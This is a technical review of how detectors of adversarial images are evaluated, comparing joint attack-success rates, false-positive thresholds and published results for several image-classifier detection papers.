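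Malinin and Gales concluded that attacks are not a great security concern if the detector uses the right measure of uncertainty, though they called for tests with stronger attacks. That conclusion was too confident, because their attack ran for at most 100 steps. In a follow-up with a new training method, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), they ran an aware attack for up to 1,000 steps. The Joint Success Rate on CIFAR-10 was 25% for the prior network and 50% for the other systems. This time they claimed only that a successful attack on a prior network takes much more computation. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100.

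The follow-up describes 50% as the maximum, although the 2018 paper reported rates above 90%. The 50% limit applies to attacks that imitate clean images perfectly. If every attack fools the classifier and attacked images have exactly the same scores as clean ones, a threshold that rejects a share r of clean images lets through 1 − r of the attacks, and the two shares are equal at r = 50%. An attack that makes images look more natural to the detector than clean ones can exceed 50%, but a designer who noticed could reverse the detector.

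The denominator in the follow-up is also unclear. Its appendix repeats the 2018 formula, which divides by all attempts, but its main text says that the false-positive rate uses only successful attacks. For the worked example, the first reading gives 16% and the second 20%. The gap widens as more attacks fail. For an attack that fools the classifier 40% of the time, the second reading would give 2.5 times the first. A footnote supports the appendix's reading, because it says that the minimum AUROC can be slightly above 50% when some attacks fail, which makes sense only if failed attacks are counted.

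### A threshold from clean images alone

Qin and colleagues used the distance between an image and the network's redrawing of it as their score. Their main network ends in one group of neurons, called a capsule, for each label. Each capsule outputs several numbers that represent how strongly its label is present and details of the example's appearance, such as its pose. The network picks the label with the strongest capsule, sets the outputs of all other capsules to zero, and redraws the image from the remaining capsule's output.

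Two conventional networks serve as comparisons for the capsule network. One reconstructs the image only from the neurons assigned to the predicted label, as the capsule network does. The other, the plain reconstruction network, uses all the neurons in its last hidden layer. All three networks have the same number of adjustable parameters and mislabel 0.6% or 0.7% of clean MNIST digits.

The 95th-percentile rule came from an earlier version of the method, which *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) tested on the same three kinds of network. The rule uses only clean validation images, so a designer can set the threshold before any attack exists. Unlike the equal-error point, this threshold stays the same for every attack.

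Neither paper argues that the resulting FPR of 5% is the right figure. To show results at other FPRs, Qin and colleagues plotted the Undetected Rate against the FPR over a range of thresholds. Malinin and Gales had proposed essentially the same curve, using the share of clean inputs accepted instead of the share rejected.

### The Undetected Rate

Frosst and colleagues had reported how often attacks worked, how often the detector flagged attacked images, and how often it flagged the successful ones. Qin and colleagues replaced the two detection rates with one figure for the whole system. Let f(x′) be the label that the network gives to an attacked image x′, d(x′) the distance to its redrawing, and θ the threshold. The Undetected Rate is the share of all attacked images for which

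- f(x′) = t and d(x′) ≤ θ, if the attacker wants a specific label t
- f(x′) ≠ y and d(x′) ≤ θ, if any label other than the true one, y, will do.

The capsule network results include an extreme example of why the TPR alone isn't enough to judge a system's safety. A simple targeted attack fooled the network only 3% of the time on MNIST, and the detector flagged all of those images. The system would have been equally safe with a TPR anywhere from 3% to 100%, depending on how many of the unsuccessful attack images the detector also flagged.

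The next table gives their MNIST results for attackers unaware of the detector, as success rate/Undetected Rate in percent. FGSM is the simple attack, PGD is a stronger attack that takes many small steps, and CW is Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Attack | Capsule network | Conventional, winning label only | Plain reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, targeted | 3/0 | 16/0 | 37/0 |
| PGD, targeted | 86/0 | 95/0 | 100/0 |
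| CW, targeted | 99/2 | 89/8 | 100/47 |
| PGD, untargeted | 99/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| CW, untargeted | 100/19 | 100/28 | 100/63 |

The untargeted CW attack fooled every network every time, so the classifier attack success rate is the same for all of them. The Undetected Rate ranges from 19% for the capsule network to 63% for plain reconstruction. When a paper reports both rates, readers can also calculate the detector's TPR on successful attacks, which is 1 − (Undetected Rate / success rate). For untargeted CW, the TPR is 81% for the capsule network and 37% for plain reconstruction.

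The capsule network did not always perform best. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, untargeted PGD fooled the capsule network 87% of the time and the two conventional networks 100% of the time. But the attack both fooled the classifier and escaped detection 51% of the time against the capsule network, compared with 24% and 34% against the others. The capsule network did worst on this combined measure because its detector caught only about 41% of the successful attacks, so comparing the systems only by how often their classifiers were fooled would favor the wrong one.

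On SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, the untargeted CW attack had an Undetected Rate of at least 90% against all three networks. Qin and colleagues attributed this to the score, because the distance between two colour images is a poor measure of how similar they look.

The untargeted rate also includes errors that the attack didn't cause. On unaltered MNIST digits, the capsule network's pair was 0.6/0.2, so it made undetected errors on 0.2% of images. That hardly matters on MNIST, but the capsule network mislabels 9.6% of clean Fashion-MNIST images and 10.7% of clean SVHN images, and the formula counts an image that was already mislabeled as a success for the attacker. A baseline measured on clean images would show how much of each rate the attack caused.

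### When the attacker knew about the redrawing

Qin and colleagues then ran an attack that took the detector into account, and they tuned it separately for each network to get the highest Undetected Rate. The table compares this detector-aware attack with ordinary PGD. Both attacks are targeted. The last column is calculated from the two figures for the detector-aware attack.

| Images and network | PGD, unaware | PGD, aware | Successful aware attacks flagged |
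|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, capsule | 86/0 | 50.7/33.7 | 34% |
| MNIST, plain reconstruction | 100/0 | 95.5/71.2 | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST, capsule | 55/10 | 53.7/29.8 | 45% |
| SVHN, capsule | 84/46 | 82.0/79.2 | 3% |
| SVHN, plain reconstruction | 100/86 | 99.5/99.3 | 0.2% |

Against the capsule network on MNIST, the aware attacker fools the classifier much less often, but it fools the classifier and goes undetected a third of the time instead of never. Judged by classifier attack success rate alone, the more dangerous attack would look weaker. On SVHN, the detector does worse than chance, flagging 3% of the images that fooled the capsule network and, by construction, about 5% of clean ones.

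The paper reports two different results for the aware targeted attack on Fashion-MNIST against the conventional network that redraws the input from the winning label: 89.8/84.4 in the main table and 78.1/72.0 in the appendix. The appendix also lists 89.8/84.4 for a different, untargeted attack, so the main table's figures are probably a copying error. The capsule network performs better with either pair.

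Aware attackers who had only a separately trained copy of the network did far worse than those with full access. Their targeted attacks on MNIST had rates of 4.2/1.0 against the capsule network and 11.3/4.8 against plain reconstruction. The full-access results were not an upper limit, however, since *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021) measured the same two rates for this kind of detector on Fashion-MNIST and raised both with a better attack.

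A capsule network with an overall rate of 33.7% at an FPR of 5% has an equal-error value between 5% and 33.7%. This puts the two groups' figures in a comparable form, but it doesn't rank the systems, because the groups used different images and allowed different amounts of change to them. Several later papers report a joint rate of this kind, sometimes with the separate rates that go into it.

### Faded and foggy digits

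So far every input has been either clean or attacked. Qin and colleagues also tested their networks on Corrupted MNIST, a set of digits with blur, fog, scratches and similar damage, which people can still read. Nobody designed the damage to fool a classifier, but it often does. These are some of the error rates and Undetected Rates, in percent:

| Damage | Capsule network | Conventional, winning label only | Plain reconstruction |
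|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6/0.2 | 0.7/0.3 | 0.6/0.4 |
| Contrast change | 92.0/0.0 | 72.0/32.6 | 73.4/49.4 |
| Fog | 83.7/0.0 | 66.0/0.5 | 65.6/0.1 |
| Blur | 10.3/4.1 | 6.7/4.2 | 8.9/6.4 |
| Dotted line | 4.3/0.0 | 4.2/0.0 | 3.1/0.0 |

When the contrast is changed, the capsule network misclassifies nearly every digit, but the detector flags every error. The plain reconstruction network makes fewer errors, but many go undetected. If these digits counted as attacks, the capsule system would be clearly better, with undetected errors on 0% of all images, compared with 49.4% for the plain network.

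But no attacker touched them. If they count as clean inputs, every flag is a false positive. The capsule network's detector flags at least 92.0% of them, since it flags all the errors. The plain network's detector flags between 24.0% and 50.6%, because it caught errors on 24.0% of the images and passed errors on 49.4%. The ranking of the two systems reverses, and neither FPR is anywhere near the 5% that the threshold gives on ordinary digits. (Detectors for language models run into a similar problem when the people using them write differently from the calibration set.)

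Neither way of counting fits every use. For example, a bank that sends flagged cheques to a clerk would want flags on digits the network misread, but not on digits it read correctly.

The published pairs of error rate and undetected error rate don't show whether the detector flags only misclassified images or also flags correctly classified ones. With a dotted line across the digit, the capsule network classifies 95.7% of images correctly and the detector flags all the errors, so the pair is 4.3/0.0. A detector that flagged every image with a dotted line would get the same pair. Damaged inputs therefore need their own table with four cells (correct or incorrect, flagged or not flagged), including the share of images that the network classifies correctly but the detector flags.

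### Attacks that change the picture for people too

Both formulas assume that an attacked image still shows what it showed before the attack. Qin and colleagues found that this assumption often failed for the capsule network on SVHN. When the aware attack aimed for the label 0, many of the images that fooled the classifier and went undetected looked like a 0. They argued that a detector that passes such an image may be behaving correctly.

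In a follow-up, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, called these attacks "deflected" and built a system meant to produce more of them. It flags an image if any of three checks fails:

- The redrawing must be close enough to the image.
- No other label's capsule may produce a closer redrawing.
- The network must give the redrawing the same label as the image.

Only the distance check has an adjustable threshold, so a designer can't lower the combined false positive rate below what the other two checks produce. The label check alone flagged 33.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images in a capsule network without extra training to make the labels agree.

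With the extra training, and at an FPR of 5%, the aware attack had an Undetected Rate of 28.9% on CIFAR-10. The paper compares this with 97.8% for Roth and colleagues' statistical test and 98.4% for the detector that Hosseini and colleagues trained to replace it. Those two figures are one minus the TPR, since the attacks on those systems almost always fooled the classifier. The attack on the new system fooled the classifier only 46.8% of the time, and the detector flagged about 38% of those successful attacks.

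To test for deflection, the researchers paid people online to label the digits in 1,500 SVHN images, with five people per image. Of the attacks that were made on a copy of the network and fooled the new system undetected, people gave 69.7% the attacker's label, compared with 14.3% for a conventional network without a detector. However, a detector had removed some of the attacks from the first group and none from the second. It is also unclear from the description whether images on which the five people disagreed were counted in the denominator.

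If 70% of undetected attacks actually show the attacker's digit, removing them would reduce an overall rate of 20% to 6%. The argument for removing them is that the network agrees with people about what the changed image shows, so it hasn't been fooled. That agreement defeats an attacker who wants a camera to misread a house number that passers-by still read correctly. But if the attacker only needs the system to accept a changed number, the attack has succeeded and the original 20% rate applies.

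People also have to determine the correction by looking at the images, separately for each system and type of attack. On SVHN, the share of deflected attacks was lower when the attacker had full access to the network. On CIFAR-10, the altered images did not reliably resemble the attacker's target class.

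## Frequency-based and layer-based detectors: reporting each factor and the product

Readers of Qin and colleagues' paper have to calculate what share of the successful attacks evaded the detector. The designers of two later image detectors included this share in their definitions. Reporting it with the classifier and overall success rates shows problems that the overall rate alone does not.

### Wave patterns in attacked images

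A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine grain. An attack's changes look like scattered specks in the image, but they tend to alter the same wave patterns across images. In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) trained simple detectors on clean and attacked examples to recognise these changes. Their black-box detector uses only the image, while the white-box detector also applies the transform to the outputs of the classifier's inner layers.

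They tested both on AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks that passes an image to the next attack only if the previous one failed. RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers, uses AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 steps per pixel on a scale of 255. In June 2021, the top-ranked classifier correctly labelled 66.6% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

That ranking gives a system no credit for rejecting an attacked image. Lorenz and colleagues therefore defined the attack success rate under detection (ASRD):

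ASRD = undetected successful attacks / all attacked images = FNR × ASR

Here ASR is the classifier attack success rate, and FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of attacks that the detector misses. ASRD is another name for the overall attack success rate. The second equality holds in general only if the FNR is computed over just the attacks that fooled the classifier. If it is computed over all attacked images, the formula gives the naive product.

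At 8 steps, the distinction makes no difference, because AutoAttack fooled the ordinary classifier every time. It matters for weaker attacks, as in these results for the black-box detector on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change per pixel | Classifier attack success | FNR | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 steps | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 steps | 93.1% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| 1 step | 49.6% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
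| Half a step | 12.3% | 46.7% | 5.8% |

Smaller changes are harder to detect but fool the classifier less often, so the overall success rate peaks at 1 step. An attacker who looked only at classifier success would choose 4 or 8 steps, where the detector catches almost every attack. One who looked only at evasion would choose half a step, which succeeds overall about half as often as 1 step.

It isn't clear whether the paper's FNR covers all attacked images. If it does, the true overall rate at 1 step could be anywhere from 0% to 22.7%. At half a step, about 1,230 of the 10,000 test images would have fooled the classifier, fewer than the 1,500 that the researchers say they sampled for each attack, so they either used a smaller sample or included failed attacks.

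### AutoAttack drops in the ranking

Later that year, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) compared six attacks on eight sets of images. AutoAttack, CW and DeepFool fooled the classifier every time. CW and DeepFool look for the smallest change that works, while AutoAttack can make the largest change allowed to every image.

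The researchers report an F1 score for each detector instead of an FPR:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

The FPR can still be worked out from the published miss rates and F1 scores. The miss rates are multiples of a third of a percent, which suggests 300 attacked images per test. If each test also had 300 clean images, every F1 score behind the next table matches a whole number of false alarms to the last printed digit. The table gives the overall attack success rate and then this implied FPR, in percent, for one of the white-box detectors (a random forest, which combines many decision trees). ImageNet contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and CelebA-HQ contains pictures of faces.

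| Images | AutoAttack | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3/6 | 47.0/50 | 40.7/58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0/5 | 54.0/46 | 55.0/45 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels wide | 0.3/0 | 52.0/48 | 51.3/48 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 0.0/1 | 52.7/47 | 58.3/42 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 0.3/3 | 46.7/53 | 53.3/47 |
| CelebA-HQ, 32 pixels | 9.7/13 | 49.3/25 | 40.7/44 |
| CelebA-HQ, 64 pixels | 0.0/0 | 51.3/47 | 57.0/46 |
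| CelebA-HQ, 128 pixels | 0.0/0 | 56.3/28 | 51.0/46 |

Without a detector, all three attacks succeed 100% of the time. With one in place, AutoAttack almost never succeeds on seven of the eight sets, while the other two succeed about half the time. Three simpler attacks, including FGSM and PGD, never exceed 1.4% on those seven sets, and AutoAttack does better than all three on the smallest faces, so it isn't consistently the least successful of the six.

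The implied FPRs show that the detector performed close to chance against DeepFool and CW. If every attack fools the classifier and the detector flags images at random, the overall rate and the FPR add up to 100%, and most of the pairs for these two attacks have sums close to that. The rates of 40% to 58% therefore reflect how often the detector flagged images at random.

The black-box random forest's low overall rate for CW on CIFAR-100, 10.3%, is a more misleading sign of a good defence. The F1 score implies that the random forest flagged 269 of the 300 attacked images and the same number of the 300 clean ones. The paper prints an asterisk instead of the overall rate for five other black-box results, all with implied FPRs of 75% or more.

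At an FPR of 5%, a guessing detector would miss 95% of attacks, so a comparison at a fixed FPR would probably widen the gap between AutoAttack and the other two attacks. However, the researchers trained a separate detector for each attack, so AutoAttack's near-zero rates are for a detector trained on AutoAttack examples. A real system has to use one detector against whatever attacks it receives.

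### What the ranking can support

Lorenz and colleagues argue that AutoAttack at 8 steps is unrealistically strong, and that RobustBench is a poor guide to robustness in practice. Their results do show that RobustBench would be a bad way to rank systems with detectors. An ordinary classifier with their detector would rank above every specially trained classifier, even though DeepFool gets past it about half the time. A fair comparison would judge each system by the attack that succeeds most often against it.

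But the results don't show that AutoAttack is a weak attack. None of the six attacks took the detector into account, and AutoAttack runs no further attacks on an image once the classifier mislabels it. One of its four attacks, FAB, is hard to detect. When Lorenz and colleagues ran FAB alone on CIFAR-10 in the earlier paper, their detectors had F1 scores of 60% and 55%, below the 67% that flagging every image would score on a balanced test. In the usual sequence, FAB runs only on the images on which the previous attacks failed, and at 8 steps there are presumably few of those.

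The size of the changes also matters, because AutoAttack is easy to detect when it changes pixels by 8 steps but not when it changes large photographs by only 1. On ImageNet photographs in the earlier paper, AutoAttack with pixel changes limited to 1 step fooled the classifier 99.9% of the time, and its overall success rate against the black-box detector was 43.6%. By the same calculation as before, that detector flagged 56% of attacked images and 55% of clean ones.

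### Inconsistencies between layers

The second detector, from Yun and colleagues, assumes that an attack causes a sudden jump at a few of the classifier's layers. It has two components:

- Recovery testing trains small networks to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the output of the last inner layer. The score is high when the reconstruction is poor and the errors are concentrated in a few layers.
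- Logit-layer testing transforms the image slightly and compares the change in the classifier's final output with the change in its inner layers. The score is high when the classifier is undecided and its output shifts a lot although the inner layers shift little.

To combine them, the detector finds where each score ranks among the scores of clean images and converts that rank to a position on the standard normal curve. With r and l for the two positions, the combined score is

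r² + l².

An image whose recovery score exceeds those of 99.9% of clean images has r = 3.09, which adds 9.5 to the total. The total averages 2 for clean images. Because the terms are squared, an unusually low score also counts as suspicious, which is the kind of two-sided test Malinin and Gales suggested.

Yun and colleagues start from the images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, and define three rates:

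- The classification success rate is the share of these images that the classifier mislabels after the attack.
- The conditional evasion rate is the share of those successful attacks that the detector doesn't flag.
- The joint success rate is the share of the original images for which both happen.

The joint rate is the product of the other two, and robust accuracy is one minus the joint rate. Leaving out images that the classifier already got wrong avoids the problem with Qin and colleagues' untargeted rate, which counted such errors as successful attacks. The paper isn't fully consistent, since its separate analysis of the whole system defines robust accuracy over all attacked images. For a classifier that is 92.5% accurate on clean images, including the ones it got wrong could change the rate by several percentage points.

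The figures in the next table come from that separate analysis and cover attackers unaware of the detector, on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 5%. The conditional evasion rate is the overall rate divided by the attack's success rate against the classifier.

| Attack | Classifier attack success | Conditional evasion | Overall attack success | Naive product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.3% | 12.4% | 9.2% | 11.3% |
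| PGD | 100% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| CW | 52.8% | 7.3% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

AutoAttack is now the most successful of the four attacks, and CW succeeds less than half as often. How easy an attack is to detect therefore depends on the detector as well as the attack. Using the wrong FNR can also change a ranking. In the table, the naive product puts FGSM narrowly ahead of AutoAttack, but the measured rates put FGSM about two points behind.

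The AutoAttack figures conflict, however. For the same kind of classifier and the same attack strength, the original 2025 preprint reports an AUROC of 99.99% for the detector, while the later system analysis reports a TPR of 88.9% at an FPR of 5% and only 93.9% at an FPR of 50%. An ROC curve through those two points can have an area of at most about 96%, so the two tests must have differed in some way.

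### Attackers who knew about both components

The main adaptive test in the original preprint used a method that Bryniarski and colleagues had developed in 2021 to attack four other detectors. A revised version of the paper adds a second adaptive attack. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 5%, with changes of up to 8 steps:

| Adaptive attack | Classifier | Detector | Robust accuracy | Overall attack success |
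|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ordinary | Recovery testing only | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| First | Ordinary | Logit-layer testing only | 17.1% | 82.9% |
| First | Ordinary | Both | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| Second | Ordinary | Both | 20.7% to 23.4% | 76.6% to 79.3% |
| Second | Trained on attacked images | Both | 93.3% to 93.6% | 6.4% to 6.7% |

Under the first attack, combining the components roughly doubles robust accuracy, but two thirds of attacks still succeed. The second attack succeeds against the same system more than three quarters of the time, so the preprint's 33.7% figure overstated the system's robustness.

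Both rows use the full detector, so the jump from about 20% to over 93% comes from changing the classifier. Robust accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the 93% the detector provides. An overall rate of 6.5% could mean that every attack fooled the classifier and the detector caught 93.5% of them, or that only 6.5% of attacks fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of those. The classification success and conditional evasion rates would distinguish these cases. The paper defines both rates but reports only robust accuracy for these attacks. In a separate test with three other classifiers trained on attacked images, robust accuracy was 75% to 83%, so the result depends on more than the detector.

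The benefit of combining the components also depends on the attack. At an FPR of 50%, the combined detector had a robust accuracy of 68.5% under the second kind of attack. Recovery testing alone had 75.6% when the attacker targeted it directly, and logit-layer testing alone had 46.5%. In this test, recovery testing would therefore have done better without logit-layer testing, though few systems could tolerate an FPR that high.

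Comparisons with other detectors can also reverse. When the first attack could change pixels by up to 8 steps, the combined detector scored 33.7% and BEYOND, a detector that relies on a separate large network, scored 13.8%. When the attacker could change pixels by only about 2.5 steps, BEYOND scored 88.4% and the combined detector scored 75.4%.

These tests leave room for stronger attacks. The second attack ran for 50 steps, half the limit in Malinin and Gales's 2018 test, whose results proved too optimistic. Yun and colleagues also tried a trial-and-error attack, but it used only the classifier's output and ignored the detector's score, so a trial-and-error attack on both might still succeed. The preprint acknowledges that an attack that disturbs many layers and the final output together would violate the detector's main assumption, and that the designers hadn't yet tested one built to do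 that. All of these figures come from the designers.

### The false-positive rate on other clean images

Each robust accuracy in the last table is for a nominal FPR of 5%, but the realised FPR depends on the calibration set. When Yun and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 clean images to set the threshold, the FPR on separate images averaged 5.25%, but it was above about 8.3% in one draw out of twenty. With 2,500 images, it was above 5.8% in one draw out of twenty.

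A larger calibration set doesn't help if the detector is used on a different kind of image from those in the set. With a threshold set on ordinary clean images, the detector flagged 6.5% of slightly blurred images, 35% of noisy ones and 79% of pixelated ones, although none had been attacked. Setting a new threshold for each kind of image brought the FPR back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. The threshold for pixelated images had to be much higher, which can only let more attacks through, so the robust accuracies measured at the original threshold no longer apply.

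## Four image detectors attacked at fixed false-positive rates

The attack that cut the robust accuracy of Yun and colleagues' system to 33.7% came from *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). In that earlier paper, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues used it against four detectors from conference papers of 2019 to 2021, which they said no one had yet broken. They fixed the false-positive rate (FPR) before counting successful attacks, so the results for four very different detectors fit in one table.

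### Success at N% false positives

Their measure is SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's threshold is set to flag N% of clean inputs. This is the overall attack success rate at an FPR of N%. The system in the first worked example has an FPR of 5% and an SR@5 of 16%.

Bryniarski and colleagues point out that different mixtures of errors can produce an SR@5 of 94%. The first and last rows below are their examples, and the middle row is one of the many combinations in between. In all three, the detector flags none of the failed attacks.

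| Attacks that fool the classifier | Attacks that fool it but get flagged | SR@5 | 1 − TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| 97% | 3% | 94% | 97% |
| 100% | 6% | 94% | 94% |

The last column is the detector's miss rate, which also counts unflagged attacks that didn't fool the classifier:

1 − TPR = SR@N + P(not fooled and unflagged).

The extra term is zero only if every attack fools the classifier or the detector happens to flag every attack that doesn't. The attacks by Hosseini and colleagues fooled the classifier so often that one minus the TPR nearly equals SR@N.

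Like robust accuracy, SR@N alone doesn't show which part of the system needs repair. In the top row only the classifier stops any attacks, and in the bottom row only the detector does.

Bryniarski and colleagues chose an FPR of 5% because many earlier papers had used it. They chose 50% as an extreme upper limit, since flagging half of all clean inputs would roughly halve the system's accuracy. One of the classifiers they attacked labels 87% of clean images correctly. With a detector set to an FPR of 50%, the system would accept and correctly label between 37% and 50% of clean images, depending on which ones the detector flags. If attacks still succeed at this FPR, lowering it to a tolerable level will not stop them.

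The two settings also cover the stricter FPR of 1% that Carlini and Wagner asked for. For a given set of attacked images, SR@N can't rise as N rises, so an SR@5 of 100% implies an SR@1 of 100%.

If a detector flagged N% of images at random, at most (100 − N)% of attacks would succeed. An SR@5 above 95% or an SR@50 above 50% therefore means that the detector flags attacked images less often than clean ones.

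### What happened to the four detectors

The attacker had full access to the classifier and the detector, and took both into account. The attacker aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, so success rates for untargeted attacks should be at least as high.

Bryniarski and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to either 1% of the brightness range (about 2.5 steps on a scale of 255) or 8 steps. They ran two versions of the attack on three of the detectors and one on the fourth. Where they ran two, the table gives the more successful version.

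| Detector | Rate first claimed | SR@5, 2.5 steps | SR@50, 2.5 steps | SR@5, 8 steps | SR@50, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

With changes of up to 8 steps, every attack succeeded at an FPR of 5%. Even at an FPR of 50%, all four detectors did worse than random flagging. The paper's conclusion reports 0% accuracy and 0% detection for all four at an FPR of 5%. That is correct for 8 steps, but at 2.5 steps, 17% of the attacks on the dense-layer detector failed. That detector is also the only one with an SR@50 below 50%, but SR@50 doesn't show whether the detector or the classifier stopped the 55.9% of attacks that failed.

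The paper's text and table disagree about the honeypot detector. The attack's success rate is above 99.9% "even at a 50% false positive rate" in the text, but 93% for small changes and 92% for larger ones in the table. The text would match the table at a 5% FPR, so the sentence may name the wrong FPR. Either way, the detector is useless, because the attack succeeds more than 90% of the time even at a 50% FPR.

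The rate falls from 93% to 92% when the attacker may change the images more, which is also odd. An attacker allowed 8 steps could send the same images as one allowed 2.5, so the best possible attack can't get worse. The measured rates are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

The choice of attack made a large difference for one detector, dense-layer analysis. At 2.5 steps, the less successful version had an SR@5 of 37.4%, compared with the 83% in the table. But it did better than the other version against the sensitivity-inconsistency detector.

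### What the first claims measured

The figures in the "rate first claimed" column are not fully comparable. The 2% for the honeypot detector is for attackers unaware of it. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to associate small planted patterns, or trapdoors, with particular labels. An attack that searches for a way to produce one of those labels tends to imitate the trapdoor. The detector flags an image if the classifier's internal activity on it is too similar to its activity on images that contain a trapdoor.

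On CIFAR-10, with trapdoors for all ten labels and a false-positive rate of 5%, this detector caught between 94% and 100% of images from six kinds of attack. It missed about 2.6% on average. The overall attack success rate can't exceed the miss rate, so a claim of about 2% is reasonable.

But Shan and colleagues also published much worse figures. After a conference accepted their paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the detector, and the final version includes two attacks he designed to account for the trapdoors. On MNIST, one of them succeeded nearly 90% of the time with the detector in place. An amended detector, which compares only a random 5% of the classifier's neurons, reduced this to about 40%. Shan and colleagues wrote that the attacks "effectively break" the basic version and called the results for the amended one preliminary. Bryniarski and colleagues describe the detector as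 selecting neurons at random, so a rise from 40% to 100% is probably a fairer summary than one from 2% to 100%, although the 40% and 100% figures come from different images.

The 13% for dense-layer analysis is for an FPR of 20%, not 5%. In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to recognise attacks from the activity in the classifier's dense (fully connected) layers. They didn't report results at an FPR of 5%, and the nearest figures Bryniarski and colleagues could find were, according to a footnote, a "13% TPR at a 20% FPR". That would be worse than guessing, so the 13% must be the miss rate.

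That explains the "at most", but the limit applies only at an FPR of 20%. The detector misses at least as many attacks at 5% as at 20%, so the original figures don't imply that SR@5 was 13% or less.

Sperl and colleagues' own average results on CIFAR-10 were already weak, with a false-positive rate of 22% and a miss rate of 16%. Their design sends every alarm to a human expert, who would have to review more than one in five clean images. When detectors were tested on the attack they were trained to catch, the lowest F1 score was 0.727, while flagging every image would have scored 0.667. Sperl and colleagues nevertheless described the method as viable for real-world applications. Average results on MNIST were much better, with a false-positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 1%.

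Tian and colleagues' sensitivity-inconsistency detector runs each image through the classifier and a transformed copy of it, and treats large disagreements as a sign of attack. Tian and colleagues reported only the AUROC, which was 0.95 for the attack they found hardest to detect. That figure is compatible with catching no attacks at an FPR of 5%, because an ROC curve that stays at zero up to that point and then jumps to 100% has an area of exactly 0.95. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore had to measure the "claimed" rate themselves, and got 9% by running an ordinary attack on the designers' code.

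The steganalysis result comes from a rebuilt detector. Steganalysis is the search for messages hidden in pictures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, used its statistics on neighbouring pixels to detect attacks. They said existing attacks on detectors couldn't be applied directly to theirs because it wasn't a neural network, and they left the problem open. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the detector's final stage with a small neural network and used only the simpler of its two sets of statistics, so the 98.8% shows that those statistics don't reliably reveal an attack. They argued that the richer set follows the same principle, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

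The testers sent their results for the honeypot and dense-layer detectors to the original designers, who confirmed them. For these two detectors, that rules out the most obvious objection to a retest, that the testers implemented the detector incorrectly.

### A check that needs no attack

Retests like these require working code and considerable effort, whereas Tramèr's argument that detection is nearly as hard as classification requires only published figures. He defines robust error as the share of clean images on which a system fails. The system fails on a clean image if it mislabels or flags it, or if any altered version within distance ε gets past the detector with a wrong label. Robust error combines both kinds of mistake in one number, as Malinin and Gales's equal-error point does, but at a fixed threshold.

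Few papers report this number, so Tramèr estimated it from the rates they do report:

robust error ≤ clean error + FPR + miss rate.

Here the clean error is the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels. The sum is usually too high, because it counts an image twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector flags it, and because it treats every missed attack as successful. If a paper reports the overall attack success rate, using that rate in place of the miss rate gives a tighter estimate. In the worked example, with a clean error of 8%, an FPR of 5% and a miss rate of 30%, the sum is 43%. Using the overall attack success rate of 16% reduces the sum to 29%, which raises the lower bound on robust accuracy from 57% to 71%.

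### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's theorem shows that a system with robust error β at distance ε can be converted into a classifier that cannot reject inputs and has robust error of at most β at distance ε/2. When the original system flags an image, the new classifier searches within distance ε/2 for an unflagged image and uses that image's label.

The proof depends on counting flagged clean images as errors, because an unflagged clean original guarantees that the search finds something. If a system could flag the original and still qualify as robust on it, the search might find nothing, and the classifier would have to guess. A designer therefore can't leave out the FPR when applying the theorem.

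A similar result is well known for error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a system with a detector that is robust at ε, by flagging every image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. The system's clean accuracy may drop to the classifier's accuracy under attack. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4 steps would give a system with at least 79% robust accuracy at 8 steps, but that system might mishandle up to 21% of clean images.

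Some limits on classifiers carry over to detectors in the same way. For certain artificial tasks, other researchers had proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a high robust error at some distance. It follows that adding a detector can't avoid this trade-off at twice that distance. (The paper prints half the distance here, which looks like a slip, since its theorem gives twice.)

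### What the impractical search costs the argument

The search is far too slow to run on a real network, so nobody can build the classifier and measure it. This weakens the argument considerably. Human vision is presumably a robust classifier, so it is not surprising when a detector paper's results imply only that one exists.

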